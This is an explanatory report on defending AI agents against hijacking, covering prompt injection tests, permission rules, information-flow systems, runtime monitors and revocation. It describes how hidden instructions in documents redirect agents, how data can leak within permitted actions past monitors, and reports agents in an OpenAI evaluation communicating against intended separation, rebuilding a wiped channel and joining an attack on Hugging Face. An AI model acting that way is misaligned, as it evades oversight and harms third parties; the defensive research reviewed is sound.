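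The draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommends that a person's refresh token last no longer than the time allowed between logins. For software, which has no such login, they recommend detecting compromise, registering the device and, where possible, binding the token to a key.

A thief may also use the time to obtain other credentials. Wes cites a CISA exercise in which a red team used a stolen refresh token to obtain a new credential for an application. That credential still worked after the organisation's first response, which focused on the user. The averages in the table exclude this kind of access, which lasts until somebody finds and revokes the new credential.

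### Copied tokens, shared devices and valid keys

Binding is a strong defence against a thief who has only a copied token. NIST recommends DPoP for both people and software, and says it can mitigate many kinds of token theft. At BeyondTrust, DPoP would have blocked the intruder if Okta's API had required a proof, because the recording of the browser's traffic would have contained a token but no private key. It is less clear whether DPoP would have prevented the Drift thefts, because if Drift had kept the private keys in ordinary files in its cloud environment, the attackers could have copied them along with the tokens.

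An intruder on the officer's laptop can use the private key without copying it, because hardware that keeps the key from leaving the machine can still sign whatever a program on that machine submits. Fett and colleagues accept this limit for malicious code inside a web application, and see no feasible defence except keeping such code out. Binding still makes the intruder's work harder, because requests have to go through the laptop, where device monitoring may find the intruder's software, and access ends when the officer shuts the laptop down. Revocation ends the current session but doesn't remove the intruder from the laptop.

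An insider's key, device and session are all genuine. Revocation helps when an employer dismisses someone, because a warning to every application can close sessions that would otherwise last for hours or days. It would not have stopped Philip Cummings's partners, because they were using client codes that worked until somebody changed them.

The officer's hijacked agent also holds a valid key. When it requests the department's salaries, it signs the proof correctly, and the database confirms that the request came from the agent's software. A one-hour limit does not stop the agent from sending an e-mail within seconds. If someone notices, revocation can prevent only later e-mails.

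An individual's 2026 proposal to the IETF addresses this problem, noting that a compromised agent "retains full role authority". It would replace general tokens with short-lived ones that each permit a single declared action on a single resource, so a token for saving a shortlist couldn't be used to read salaries. This would protect the officer only if something other than the hijacked agent decided which actions to declare.

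## Experiments in limiting what an authenticated agent may do

A hijacked agent signs its requests with a genuine key, so binding its token to that key does not stop the agent. An organisation can still limit which actions the agent's credential allows and what values the agent may use in them, and it can require a person's consent for some actions. Researchers test these limits by giving agents working tools, placing hostile instructions in the material the agents read, and counting how often the agents follow those instructions.

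Suppose a company's accounts clerk uses an agent to pay invoices. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier in the company's register and orders a bank transfer. One document, apparently from the company's regular paper supplier, contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank details to a new account, which belongs to a thief. Whether the thief gets paid depends on whether the agent follows the instruction and on what the controls around the agent allow.

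### How often agents obey

Many of these experiments use a test called *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, each with invented data and working tools. It includes 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file. Each setting also has a list of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases, including 144 from the bank's 16 tasks and nine goals.

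AgentDojo reports three figures:

- the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it;
- the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

Ordinary program code determines each result by inspecting the mailbox or bank account afterwards. A language model could judge more kinds of task, but text that had fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

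In 2024, attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. Even without an attack, every model completed less than 66% of the tasks. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker models that tried to obey the attacker often failed to do what the attacker wanted.

An attack's success rate also depends on how much effort went into developing it. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack worked in 11% of the workspace cases. Institute staff and British colleagues then developed new attacks against that model using some of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack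 worked in 81% of cases, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings.

CAISI also found that repeated attempts helped the attackers, raising their average success rate across five chosen goals from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never all fail, so the agent must have resisted some of the goals fairly consistently.

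Those figures are dated, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but with roughly 19,000 attempts per model, a single success does not show that a model is easy to hijack. Success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable ones were not always more resistant. Attacks that beat a resistant model often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was rare.

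Newer models resist the standard attacks better. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) measured attack success rates on AgentDojo of 39.9% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.8% against Anthropic's later Claude Sonnet 4, both without added defences. But a low success rate for fixed attacks can be misleading. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to their target. The PIGuard filter, one of the ten, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but adapted attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. A current model will probably refuse most hostile instructions, but an attacker who can try many times will probably find one it follows.

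Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a document said. "Pay the attached invoice" is therefore a safer request than "Deal with this supplier's e-mail", because it names the action and leaves only the details to the document.

### The clerk's full token and a narrower one

If the agent holds the clerk's token, it can do whatever the clerk can do, including editing the supplier register. If it obeys the document, it changes the bank details, and the accounting system records the change as the clerk's. Later payments to the paper supplier go to the thief too, even those a colleague makes by hand.

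A delegated credential avoids this impersonation. In the on-behalf-of flows that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the agent presents its own credential and the clerk's token to the authorisation server, which issues a new token. The new token identifies the clerk and the agent separately and can carry fewer permissions than the clerk's own. The agent needs to read invoices, read the register and order transfers, so the server can leave out permission to edit the register. The accounting system then rejects the change of bank details, even if the document led the agent to attempt it.

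The thief can still succeed if the transfer tool accepts any account number, because the agent can enter the thief's number in the payment. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. Their closest equivalent to a task-scoped token was a filter that made the model choose its tools before reading any outside material, then removed the other tools. It cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many of the users' tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something. The filter fails when an agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need.

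Some connections between agents and tools don't allow such narrow permissions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for these connections. Otsuka and colleagues report that an agent authenticated to an MCP server gets access to every tool on it. If one server offers both transfers and edits to the register, the company has to separate them itself.

### Passing authority from one agent to another

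Delegated credentials become a weaker safeguard as work passes through more agents. The clerk's agent might send the approved payments to a second agent at an outside payroll and payments firm, which uses a third to deal with the bank. Each step should narrow the permission, for example from "pay this month's invoices" to "pay £1,200 to the paper supplier". Otsuka and colleagues call this scope attenuation and give two reasons it is hard to enforce.

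No widely deployed token format carries a chain of delegation that every service along the way can verify back to the clerk. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. The bank may call a permission "standard payments" and the accounting system may call one "pay invoices", and neither system can automatically determine whether going from one to the other narrowed or widened the authority. Transaction tokens, a design from the Internet Engineering Task Force, are meant to carry the user's identity and the details of the original request through a chain of services that trust one another. These tokens help within a company but less with an outside firm that uses a different system.

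Even if the chain of delegation could be verified, the agent would still be a confused deputy, because a payment to the thief's account would trace back correctly to the clerk through permissions that narrowed at every step.

### Rules on the values in a tool call

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, checks both which tool the agent uses and what it puts into each call. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions. For the invoices, one rule could allow a transfer only when the amount is at most £5,000 and the account is on a list of suppliers' accounts. Ordinary code compares each call with the rules. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule is blocked. The agent then receives an error message and can continue with its other work. This policy would block the transfer to the thief because the account in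 the document is not on the list.

Nobody can write a separate policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts one from the user's task before the agent has read any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent gets more information, and some changes are necessary. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an e-mail, and the agent can't tell that it needs to post on Slack until it opens the e-mail. But a hostile document could also cause the model to propose a change.

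Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, when the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink.

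This guarantee does not cover attacks that only narrow the policy. Suppose the first policy allows transfers to any account because the model does not yet have the supplier's account number. If the model then reads the thief's document and restricts transfers to the thief's account, the change goes through without approval because it narrows the policy. A company can prevent this by putting a fixed list of accounts in what Shi and colleagues call a generic policy, which overrides anything the model writes.

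On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks against GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The first policy, with no later changes, reduced it to 2.5%. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled the legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

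Other researchers have partly confirmed these results. Ma and colleagues found that five defences almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Of these, only Progent held up equally well against their adaptive attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reran Progent on all of AgentDojo. The agent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and at least 20 of the 629 attacks (about 3%) succeeded. That rate is higher than Progent's own figure but far below the rate for an undefended GPT-4o.

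### A plan made before reading the invoice

In 2025, a group led by Debenedetti introduced CaMeL, which stops the document from influencing the plan at all. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the system and describes how it works. A run on the invoices would go as follows.

1. A planning model sees the clerk's request but none of the invoices. It writes a short program that opens each invoice, extracts the supplier's name and the amount, looks up the account in the register and orders the transfer.
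2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the text of the invoice to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the name and the amount.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tags on the values in the call and allows or refuses it.

The request to change the bank details has no effect here because the program has no step for editing the register, and the model that reads the request cannot add one.

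The tags address a different weakness. The planning model might have written a reasonable-looking program that takes the account number from the invoice instead of the register, which would let the thief supply the number. The interpreter uses the tags to track that the number came from the invoice, and a policy can block payment to any account number from that source.

In the *SecureClaw* rerun, none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Some of that loss may come from adapting CaMeL to another group's test setup, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports a large loss. CaMeL completed about half as many banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off.

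CaMeL is also slow, because the planning model often has to rewrite its program several times. *ToolFence* (2026), another paper that promotes its own defence, timed it on 200 AgentDojo cases. CaMeL took 81.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for an agent with no defence. A clerk waiting for an answer would notice the delay, though it hardly matters for a monthly batch of invoices.

The planning model also needs to be told in advance what a tool's output will look like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, had to add a full description of every tool's output before the agents could do reasonably well. The paper treats this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

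Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's tracking is incomplete. A program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, and CaMeL's tags can miss this. CaMeL also does not track the loop that restarts a blocked program. These gaps could leak confidential data but would not obviously help the thief redirect a payment. Garby and colleagues also built an agent on a system whose tracking they proved sound by computer. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

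### Labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tracks data from its source but lets its planning model adjust the plan as results come in. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label records who may read it.

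When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. Anything derived partly from an untrusted document is untrusted, and only people who could read all the sources may read the result. If the clerk and the supplier can read the invoice, and the clerk and her manager can read the register, then

{clerk, supplier} ∩ {clerk, manager} = {clerk},

so the agent may not send a text based on both to the supplier.

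One policy based on these labels lets the agent take a consequential action only if the decision depended on trusted data alone. Another lets it send information only to people allowed to read it. A simple agent would lose most of its usefulness under the first policy, because reading one untrusted invoice would make everything it did afterwards untrusted. FIDES therefore hides the invoice in a variable, a named container that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading its contents. A policy can require the decision to pay and the account number to be trusted while letting the amount come from the invoice. The policy therefore blocks the thief's account number wherever the agent tries to use it.

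Sometimes the plan has to depend on what a document contains. In that case, FIDES can send a question to a separate model that has no tools and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and an eight-digit account number needs about 27, so an attacker can't pass an account number through one. The document may still cause the model to give the wrong answer.

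Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An agent with neither labels nor policies carried out 152 attacks, and FIDES with its policies switched off carried out 21. With the policies on, AgentDojo's checks counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and rejected all three. In some such cases, AgentDojo had counted an action that the policy had blocked.

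The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell in every setting:

| Setting | No defence | Policies on a simple agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 52% of tasks and the undefended agent about 82%, weighting each setting by its number of tasks. Some failures were the model's own mistakes, such as confusing one variable with another, and better models make fewer of them. With OpenAI's o1, a later model, the completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, and today's models would probably do better still.

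Better models will not remove the other failures, because the policy is designed to block these actions. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks the action because the file is untrusted. It would also block the request if the paper supplier really had changed banks and sent a letter about it. The genuine letter and the thief's letter come from the same kind of source and request the same action, so a rule based on origin treats them alike.

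### The three systems compared

The table collects the main results. The researchers used different models and adaptations, so small differences between rows mean little.

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | 1.0% | About as many as without it |
| Progent, *SecureClaw* | At least 3% | 61% |
| CaMeL, *SecureClaw* | 0% | 30% |
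| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | 0%, after a check by hand | 52% |

Costs and running times are harder to compare. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested CaMeL and FIDES on 17 tasks in which an agent operates an ordinary desktop computer. Model usage cost $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES, or about $0.32 and $4.47 per task. Paying an invoice should cost less because it takes far fewer steps than navigating a desktop. Shi and colleagues give no running time for Progent, which needs extra model calls to write and update its policies.

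Researchers with rival systems carried out most of the reruns, so they had some reason to accept poor results for competing systems. Still, the pattern matches what Costa and colleagues found in their own system. The two defences that track where data came from stopped every attack they were tested on, but also blocked a good deal of legitimate work.

### The case for a check outside the model

All three systems make the final decision in ordinary code. An attacker can keep rewording a prompt until a language model accepts it, but no wording changes the result when code compares an account number with a list. Ma and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who knew a defence fully and could inspect the model raised their success rate back above 90% against many published defences. That was a worst case, and people often helped write the attacks. But PIGuard lost its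 perfect protection against attackers who could observe only whether an attempt had worked.

Industry opinion has moved the same way. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 substantive comments on NIST's request for information about agents. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, all argued for at least one layer of deterministic enforcement outside the model. Some of these firms sell security products, but the experiments support them on this point.

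The main objection is that somebody has to write the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and people make mistakes writing those by hand. For *Agent-Sentry* (2026), researchers wanted to test Progent on seven agents but found ready-made policies for only four, so they had to write the other three sets themselves. FIDES needs a label for every source of data. To label AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the test's attacks used it. A company could not label its own data this way because it has no list of future attacks.

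Verizon found that organisations take months to correct excessive permissions, which suggests that many would write these rules badly. The rules could be too loose, which would give a false sense of safety, or so strict that they stop work until somebody loosens them.

The objection is more serious for some jobs than for others. Paying invoices is repetitive, and an accounts department already has a supplier register, purchase orders and spending limits, which provide most of a policy. An assistant that answers whatever its user asks has nothing comparable. The rules also make a payment agent less useful only occasionally, because an agent that pays known suppliers rarely needs to follow instructions in a document, whereas an assistant that works through its user's inbox constantly needs to. Deterministic rules therefore seem well worthwhile for narrow jobs that move money or data, but much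 less convincing as the sole protection for a general assistant.

### Approval by a person

A person can approve exceptions that fixed rules would block. When the agent asks to change the paper supplier's account, the clerk can call the supplier on the number already in the register. If the supplier confirms the change, she approves it; otherwise, she has detected an attempted theft.

The clerk may also click "yes" without checking. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead to confirmation fatigue, where people approve by habit. Suppose the company pays 200 invoices a day and the clerk has to approve each one. In a year of 250 working days she would see 50,000 requests, of which perhaps one is fraudulent. Checking them properly, at five minutes each, would take more than 4,000 hours. If rules handled the routine payments and she saw only new or changed accounts, say two a day,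 checking those just as carefully would take about 42 hours a year.

In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval. Shi and colleagues compared a user who approved everything with a careful reviewer who checked the first policy and every widening. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time with the careless user and 0% with the careful one. The difference is small because the rules had already stopped most attacks, which is encouraging for companies whose employees are too tired to review requests carefully. But the careful reviewer was assumed to be alert to security, and the test did not measure how ordinary employees behave after months of prompts.

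Software outside the agent should also write the approval prompt, because a hijacked agent could describe the change to the clerk as routine. The prompt should show her the old account, the new account and the document that the new one came from. Otsuka and colleagues describe a standard that sends such requests to the user's own registered device, so that the agent can't approve them itself. They doubt that it can keep up with the number of actions that agents take.

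Several companies that wrote to NIST want approval to depend on what is at stake. Wallsten and Oh Lam mention a scenario from Docusign, a contract-signing software company, in which an agent renews a $1 million contract without any checkpoint. A threshold based on monetary value would catch that renewal but miss a change of bank details, which moves no money when the agent makes it.

### The invoice that every rule permits

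The next table shows what happens if the agent obeys the thief's document. The middle two rules come on top of the task-scoped token.

| Control | Changing the register | Paying the thief's account directly | A genuine change of bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's full token | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Task-scoped token | Fails | Succeeds if the tool accepts any account | Fails; the clerk must make the change |
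| Rule on the account and amount | Fails | Fails | Fails until someone updates the list |
| Information-flow rule | Fails | Fails | Fails until a trusted person enters it |
| Human approval | Depends on the clerk | Depends on the clerk | Succeeds if the clerk approves |

A company that used all of these controls could still lose money to a dishonest supplier. Suppose the agent must confirm that goods have arrived before it pays. The company ordered 100 boxes of paper, and the supplier delivered 80. The supplier's invoice charges for all 100 and includes an instruction for the agent to treat the delivery as complete.

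If the agent obeys, it orders a transfer that its task-scoped token allows. The account matches the register and the amount matches the purchase order, so the transfer passes the rule on values. In a system like FIDES, the planning model never receives the invoice. It queries the separate model about whether the delivery was complete, gets a one-word answer, and pays a trusted account. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a document can make the separate model give a wrong answer, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need no extra permission. The clerk sees a supplier she knows and the sum she expected, so she approves the payment, and the company pays for 20 boxes that never arrived.

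## Experiments in watching running agents and containing them

A rule on tool calls covers only the actions an agent takes through those calls. An agent that can write and run its own programs may open files and connections in other ways. Some researchers therefore watch what an agent does while it runs, and restrict or stop it when it breaks a limit. Some harm may occur first, so the value of this approach depends on how much the agent can do before anyone stops it.

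### A hijacked agent on a shared supercomputer

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that monitors AI agents on a supercomputer shared by many research groups. A scientist might have an agent analyse genetic data for one project. The agent runs under the scientist's account, with the same login tickets and file permissions. If the scientist also belongs to two other projects, the agent can read those projects' data too.

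Li and colleagues test four ways of hijacking such an agent:

- instructions hidden in a data file on shared storage;
- text that another user's job leaves in a temporary folder on the same machine;
- a compromised tool that returns instructions along with its results;
- several hijacked agents that cooperate, with one copying data to a shared folder and another sending it out.

The agent also needs an encrypted connection to its language model, which usually runs elsewhere. The supercomputer has to allow this connection, and a network filter cannot read what passes through it, so a hijacked agent could hide stolen data in its prompts.

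### From the task to a list of limits

AEGIS compares what the agent does with what its task requires.

1. Before the job starts, AEGIS receives a constraint profile. This lists the files the agent may read or change, the addresses it may contact, how much data it may send, its tools, its running time and whether it may share data with other agents. The user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so that an attacker cannot substitute a looser one.
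2. While the agent runs, AEGIS records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. It does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, explains that a compromised agent has more trouble tampering with a monitor there than with one that runs alongside it.
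3. Every second, AEGIS signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile.
4. The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier raises an alert about a possible hidden channel.
5. The response depends on how serious the violation is. AEGIS can slow the job down, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

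Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation. Ordinary attestation proves which software a machine is running, and a hijacking does not change that software. Unlike statistical anomaly detection, AEGIS has no baseline to learn. If the profile forbids a file, the first attempt to open it is a violation.

### Four attacks and 42 harmless actions

Li and colleagues ran each attack three times on one large machine, and AEGIS detected it every time. The median detection delay was about 500 milliseconds, largely because they launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval, half a second before the next report. With reports every ten seconds, the delay rose to five seconds. Li and colleagues do not report how long AEGIS then took to suspend or end a job.

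The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. Recording system calls added more overhead, and a stress test that only read files took 28% longer. Most jobs would slow down much less, because they spend only part of their time reading files.

In a second set of tests, Li and colleagues ran the attacks in a controlled simulation and compared AEGIS with simpler defences.

| Defence | Attacks detected |
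|---|---|
| AEGIS with every check on | 4 of 4 |
| AEGIS without injection signatures | 3 of 4 |
| AEGIS with path rules alone | 0 of 4 |
| Filter for data leaving the network | 2 of 4 |
| Auditing of file access | 2 of 4 |
| Strict sandbox | 2 of 4 |
| Analysis of each agent's behaviour separately | 0 of 4 |

The injection signatures match known hostile wording, which an attacker can rephrase. AEGIS leaves them off by default, so the 75% result in the second row is closer to what an organisation would get without changing the settings.

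AEGIS also caught only three of the four attacks when Li and colleagues removed its limits on data volume, its check for sensitive files or its comparison across agents. Each removal let through only the attack that the missing check was meant to catch. This shows that the checks do different jobs, but also that the attacks closely match the defences. Li and colleagues wrote the attacks, the profiles and the checks, whereas an outside attacker would not design attacks to fit the checks.

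*ActPlane* (2026) tests a similar idea on a larger scale, also using eBPF to enforce rules. On 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. By design, it covers only 45% of the policies in its dataset and leaves rules about content to other tools. These figures probably show what system-call rules can do better than the other system's four out of four, although the two systems faced different tasks.

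AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions, spread over six workflows. If its false positive rate per action is f, and the actions are independent, the chance of seeing no alerts is

(1 − f)⁴².

The probability of this result falls to 5% when the false positive rate is about 7%, so the result is compatible with any rate up to about that level. At 7%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could cause 70 false alerts a day, and some of them might suspend its work. The actions in one workflow share a profile, so they are not independent. Counting each workflow as a single trial raises the upper limit to 39% of workflows. By contrast, *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a system that blocks improper requests to web applications, reports no false positives in 1,732 requests and an upper limit of 0.22%.

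### Data sent before the alarm

In the trials on real hardware, the agents sent a median of 50 to 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them, depending on the attack. Even 50 bytes is enough to hold a 256-bit encryption key, which takes up 32 bytes.

The figures are also a poor guide to how much data an attacker could take. The four attacks sent 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes in the controlled tests, where they ran to completion, and 68, 50, 519 and 503 bytes before detection on real hardware. Three had apparently sent everything by the time they were detected, and the fourth had nearly finished. An attacker with more to steal could send about 60 megabytes in half a second over a one-gigabit connection.

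Li and colleagues accept that AEGIS does not prevent the first harmful step, and suggest that some resources may need a stronger check that acts before the agent does. They also accept that an action the profile allows is not a violation, whatever its purpose. For example, a profile might allow the genetics agent to read patients' records and send a certain amount of data to its language model. If an attacker makes the agent put those records into its prompts, it is still reading permitted files and contacting a permitted address. If it also stays within its data limit, AEGIS will not detect a violation, because it measures how much data the agent sends but cannot read the content.

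Li and colleagues consider this route the hardest for existing defences, but at least one of their attacks, which came through a data file, was easier to catch because it opened a forbidden path and contacted an unapproved address.

### Valid credentials below a hijacked agent

The officer's agent might pass part of its work to a second agent, which asks a third to update the payroll system. In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) consider what happens if an attacker hijacks the first agent after it has delegated the work. The third agent's credential remains valid because that agent has done nothing wrong and nobody has revoked the credential. An enforcement point that checks only the third agent's identity and permissions will approve the update, even if the attacker caused it.

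Khan and Syed separate the authority that an agent has received, D, from the authority that it may use at time t, E(t). For each request, the policy decision point calculates

E(t) = D ∩ B(t) ∩ K(t),

where B(t) is the set of actions that the current state of this branch of work allows, and K(t) is the set that policy allows, given the reported condition of the agent and of the relevant agents above it. Because each step can only remove actions, no security report can give an agent more than it originally received.

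A warning about one agent can affect both later and earlier agents in the chain. If a monitor reports that the first agent may be compromised, the system checks the report's source and age before using it. A policy might then let the third agent keep its credential and read payroll data, but not change it. If the third agent instead reads hostile text, the system also reassesses the second agent's work on that task, but lets its unrelated work continue.

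The system can also put a branch into "jail" mode, which might allow it to read diagnostic files but not to write, publish or delegate. Jail mode only restricts permissions, so isolating the program itself requires a separate sandbox. If a necessary report is missing or too old, the system denies the request. This is safer, but it means a broken monitor could stop legitimate work.

Khan and Syed derive five properties from their definitions and work through six cases by hand, but they ran no experiment. The most basic property, that E(t) never exceeds D, follows directly from the formula. They report no delay, detection rate or count of prevented attacks, and their design depends on another system to detect the hijacking. They also leave open whether the design would do better than an existing system configured to consider the whole chain.

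The formula also starts from the wrong set if somebody has falsified the delegation records. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested their system on a simulated four-party healthcare reimbursement process. It rejected 14 of 15 attacks, with a median processing time of about 5 milliseconds. The remaining test showed that the system did not verify whether authority had narrowed in meaning as it passed along. In a separate test, an intermediary that held a shared signing key could change the recorded authority and produce valid evidence for the change. If the second agent held such a key, an attacker who hijacked that agent could enlarge the third agent's D.

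### Revoking authority that an agent has passed on

An agent can take many actions between the order to revoke its credential and the moment services stop accepting it. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates the maximum number of actions as the agent's actions per second multiplied by the credential's remaining life in seconds. At 100 actions a second, a credential that lasts 60 seconds allows up to 6,000 actions.

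Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, simulated several alternatives. Notifying services immediately, with a five-second network delay, reduced the total to 500 actions. A credential that expired after 50 actions reduced it to 50, however fast the agent worked. These results come almost directly from the formulas, since the simulation involved no real services. At 100 actions a second, the agent would have to renew a 50-action credential twice a second. The limit applies to each credential separately, so a chain of agents could take several times as many actions.

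*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports measurements from a working prototype in which the component that carried out requests checked for revocations every five seconds. After a revocation, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to start refusing requests. At Parakhin's rate of about 100 actions per second, an agent could take about 260 actions in the average delay.

Revocation can also fail to stop work that the agent has already handed to another program. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a rehearsed kill switch that revokes an agent's identity, stops its program, isolates it from the network and ends its sessions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why similar steps may not be enough. Suppose an agent has made a reservation with an outside supplier and queued a message to complete the purchase. An administrator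 cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its program has stopped. Another program then reads the message and completes the purchase.

Zhu and Wang propose ending the original grant of authority and placing a "fence" at every service to refuse later actions that depend on that grant. In their small test, a scheduled action still went through in both runs that only cancelled the task and in the one run that ended the authority without fences. Both runs with fences blocked the action. The tests involved no outside suppliers, so they do not show whether an organisation could get every supplier to install a fence. If a supplier provides no evidence, the system reports the result as indeterminate instead of assuming that the shutdown worked.

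Revoking too much access can also interrupt legitimate work. An agent that prepares job offers may work for two officers, only one of whom has been hacked. *VERA* (2026) therefore requires a system to withdraw a single link in the delegation chain and leave an agent active if another valid path still authorises it.

### Stopping bad data after other agents have read it

In July 2026, OpenAI had trouble stopping a group of its own agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), the agents used valid credentials for a shared software repository to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board, which roughly 1,200 agents used. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for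 sharing AI models.

Airlock records which agent has read which data. When an alert identifies a bad output, Airlock finds the agents that have used it and can either pause them or block only their harmful actions. Its search is wider than Agent-ZTA's, because bad data can pass through a shared folder between agents that have delegated nothing to each other.

Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the cancellation controls in A2A, a Google protocol that lets agents work together. They used the same tasks and planted faults.

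| Response to the alert | Runs with no harmful action afterwards | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock, pausing affected agents | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, blocking selected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

These results are good evidence that stopping only the source is often too late. They are weaker evidence about hijacked agents, because Zhan and colleagues supplied accurate alerts in these runs and excluded agents that adapt to evade monitoring.

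Airlock also could not undo actions taken before the alert. In a smart-home test, seven wrong lamp commands had typically gone out by the time of a late alert. Without containment, 13 more followed, which Airlock prevented. When Zhan and colleagues overloaded Airlock's central coordinator by connecting 63 sites, records arrived 52 to 91 seconds late, and 21 of 22 runs had at least one harmful action after the alert.

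Many organisations lack controls even this developed. *Delegation Without Trust* examined four popular frameworks for building agents and found that three came with no way to confine the agents and the fourth had only a partial one.

### Language models as the decision-makers

AEGIS and Agent-ZTA use fixed rules to make decisions about agents. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) instead puts agents inside the policy decision point. The system is unrelated to Agent-ZTA despite the similar name. It controls access in a simulated military network where drones and command servers from several allied countries exchange data.

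Three core agents assess the requester's identity, its certificate and known threats. If any of the core agents it consults refuses, the system denies the request. Otherwise, supporting agents assess matters such as the device's condition and recent logs. Each agent gives a trust score s and a confidence c, and the system calculates

T = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

It grants access if the score T reaches a threshold, such as 0.85 for a classified network. T resembles the weighted score in a conventional trust algorithm, except that a language model produces both the readings and the weights.

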